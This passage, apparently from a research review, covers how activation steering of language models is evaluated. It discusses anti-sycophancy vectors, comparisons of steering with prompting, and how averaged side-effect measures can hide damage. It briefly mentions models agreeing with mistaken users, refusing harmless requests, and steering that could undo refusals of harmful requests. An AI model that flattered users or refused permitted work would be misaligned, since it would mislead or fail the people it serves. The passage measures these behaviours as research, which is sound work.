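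None of these comparisons shows whether a vector against sycophancy makes a model more accurate or just more likely to disagree with users. Luo and colleagues tested this on Qwen3-14B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite. They took 64 facts and wrote two prompts for each, one in which the user is wrong and one in which the user is right, and they scored the answers in two ways. Steering raised the score for correcting a mistaken user in all four combinations of model and scoring method. In three of the four, it also lowered the score for agreeing with a user who was right, which an evaluation with only mistaken users would have missed.

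### Steering compared with prompting

Prompting is a natural baseline for measuring these performance losses because it can produce many of the same behaviours without editing activations. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* compares 19 activation steering methods with two kinds of prompting and two kinds of fine-tuning on Gemma 2 2B and 9B. The aim was to make responses mention one of 500 concepts, and a judge model rated how clearly each response did so on a scale from 0 to 2.

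The eleven measures of side effects are fluency, relevance to the instruction, knowledge, language understanding, mathematics, truthfulness, precise instruction-following, two forms of social bias, successful jailbreaks and refusals of harmless requests. For each measure $j$, the evaluation divides the deterioration by the measure's range $s_j$, then averages:

$$D(\alpha) = \frac{1}{11} \sum_{j=1}^{11} \frac{m_j(0) - m_j(\alpha)}{s_j}$$

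The formula reverses measures for which a lower value is better. The all-layer version of PSR, the method that imitates a prompt's activations, raised the concept rating by 1.20 points on the smaller model, with a side effect of 0.11, and by 1.30 points on the larger model, with a side effect of 0.12. Because the side effect is an average, 0.12 could mean that every measure lost 12% of its range, or that one measure fell sharply and the rest barely changed.

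Some activation steering methods had stronger effects than prompting, but with worse side effects. None beat prompting on both, and this result hardly depends on how the measures are weighted. It held for more than 99.8% of a million random sets of weights on each model. When the weights were concentrated on a few measures, it held for 89% of sets on the smaller model and 92% on the larger.

The next table compares some methods from earlier sections on English prompts with Gemma 2 9B. All figures are changes in ratings on a 0 to 2 scale. Each method uses the strength that gave the best combination of concept, relevance and fluency.

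| Method | Gain in concept | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 1.08 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| PSR, all layers | 1.41 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| RePS | 1.39 | 0.66 | 0.14 |
| Difference of averages | 0.46 | 0.38 | 0.14 |
| AUSteer | −0.01 | −0.01 | 0.02 |

The difference of averages, the method behind CAA, had less than half the effect of the prompt and reduced relevance about ten times as much. AUSteer, which edits a few dimensions, did no harm here but also had no effect. Its good results on reasoning tasks evidently don't extend to adding a concept.

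The result on the 9B model is stronger evidence than the result on the 2B model, where the comparison is less fair to steering. Methods that edit a single layer used layer 20 in both models, which is about halfway through the 9B model but 77% of the way through the 2B model. On AxBench, RePS had done much better at layer 10 of the 2B model.

Measuring side effects only in English can also understate them. With prompts in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish, the concept appeared in the 2B model's output about as strongly as in English for most methods. But of the 13 methods with a clear effect, which include prompting and fine-tuning, relevance fell more than in English for 11 and fluency fell more for 9. For the difference of averages, the loss of fluency rose from 0.26 in English to 0.58.

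Other evaluations cover fewer side effects. *AxBench* (2025) is best known for concluding that simple baselines outperform steering with features from sparse autoencoders. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) partly dispute this, finding that when a supervised procedure selects and labels the features, they come close to the benchmark's baseline for LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains few parameters. AxBench doesn't test unrelated abilities, so neither result shows how steering affects them.

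Sprejer and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Performance Gap*, found much larger losses with an automatic feature-steering method. Accuracy fell from 66% to 46% on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and from 87% to 73% on a 70-billion-parameter one. A simple prompt preserved accuracy but changed the behaviour only modestly. They caution that they tested one steering method on one benchmark and one family of models.

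### Averages that hide opposite effects

Steering can raise the probability of the intended answer on average while lowering it on some inputs. For example, if a vector raises this probability by 0.3 on 70 questions and lowers it by 0.2 on the other 30, the average gain is 0.15, slightly more than Raj's average for CAA.

Tan and colleagues found in 2024 that steering often has little or no effect on some inputs and the wrong effect on others. Braun reviews this evidence in a 2025 thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*. Tan and colleagues also found that some concepts are "anti-steerable", meaning that the vector produces the reverse of the intended effect (cited in *What Can We Actually Steer?*, 2025).

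In the SteerCheck experiment, CAA moved the score by 4.23 on average, but moved it by 1.5 or more in the wrong direction on at least 7 of the 128 questions. A larger average doesn't make those failures less serious if they fall on questions that matter.

Braun looked for properties of the training data that predict unreliable steering, using CAA with Llama 2 7B Chat on 36 multiple-choice data sets. Steering was more reliable when the activation differences from individual pairs pointed in similar directions, and also when the activations for the two kinds of answer were well separated along the steering vector. Researchers can check both before steering. Braun attributes the unreliability to some behaviours not corresponding well to a single direction, in which case no steering strength would make one vector reliable.

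Changing the wording of the training prompts did not solve the problem. Different kinds of prompts produced vectors that pointed in different directions but performed about equally well and tended to succeed and fail on the same datasets.

Average accuracy can hide damage from steering. If a steered model correctly answers 50 of 1,000 questions that it used to get wrong, but misses 50 that it used to get right, its accuracy stays the same even though the outcome changed on a tenth of the questions. Researchers can detect this damage by counting the questions the model newly gets wrong.

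### When the measures disagree

**Perplexity** on existing text depends only on the probabilities the model gives to the tokens that come next in that text, so it can improve even when steering has changed the output. Suppose the next word is "is" in 80% of cases and "was" in the rest, while the model gives them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. If steering changes these to 0.7 and 0.3, the average negative log-probability falls from 0.59 to 0.53, and perplexity falls with it. The KL divergence from the original model, however, rises from zero to about 0.02 nats.

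In Raj's study, the change in perplexity had a rank correlation of 0.82 with the relative dose, so perplexity is useful for detecting steering that is too strong. This correlation doesn't show that perplexity can identify the less harmful of two edits with the same dose. The correlation between collateral damage and accuracy in the COAST experiments had the same weakness. Perplexity is also measured on existing text, so it cannot detect when a steered model fails to stop writing.

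KL divergence includes the intended change, and an average over ordinary prompts can hide a severe change on a few. If steering causes 2 nats of divergence on 1% of prompts and none on the rest, the average is only 0.02 nats, even though that 1% could be the harmful requests the model used to refuse.

**Benchmark accuracy** is easier to interpret but changes only when an answer does. Luo and colleagues tested their anti-sycophancy vector for Qwen on 1,024 new factual claims. The gap between the logits of the right and wrong answers widened clearly, but accuracy did not reliably improve. Steering can also remove most of the right answer's lead without lowering accuracy. A weak model gets few hard questions right to begin with, so its accuracy on them has little room to fall. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* suggests this is one reason its measures ranked the methods less consistently on the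 2B model than on the 9B model.

Ranking methods by how often models refused harmless requests often gave a different order from the other measures, even on the larger model. This may be because some damaged models also refuse less. A model that has become worse at maths and easier to jailbreak may seem to have improved because it refuses fewer harmless requests.

**Judged coherence** covers the text that the steered model writes, which the other three measures often don't. But a fluent answer can be wrong, and a judge that rates only fluency will still give it full marks. AxBench instructs its fluency judge to ignore relevance and informativeness. The ratings are also noisy. In a check of the AxBench judges with five people, the judge's scores correlated with human ratings at 0.58, about the same as the 0.57 between humans. This supports using the judge for averages over many responses more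 than for individual ones.

An automatic judge that agrees well with people in one experiment may not do so in another. Luo and colleagues had three people label free-text answers to the prompts in which the user was mistaken or correct, and the three agreed almost perfectly with each other. The judge's agreement with their labels scored 0.56, well below the 0.80 the researchers had required in advance.

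The human labels also contradicted the scores based on answer probabilities about which model steering had improved. Those scores had suggested that steering made DeepSeek disagree with users whether or not they were right, but in free text it stated the correct fact 17 percentage points more often when the user was wrong, with no loss when the user was right. Qwen had passed one of the probability tests, but in free text it corrected mistaken users only 2 points more often, a difference that could be due to chance.
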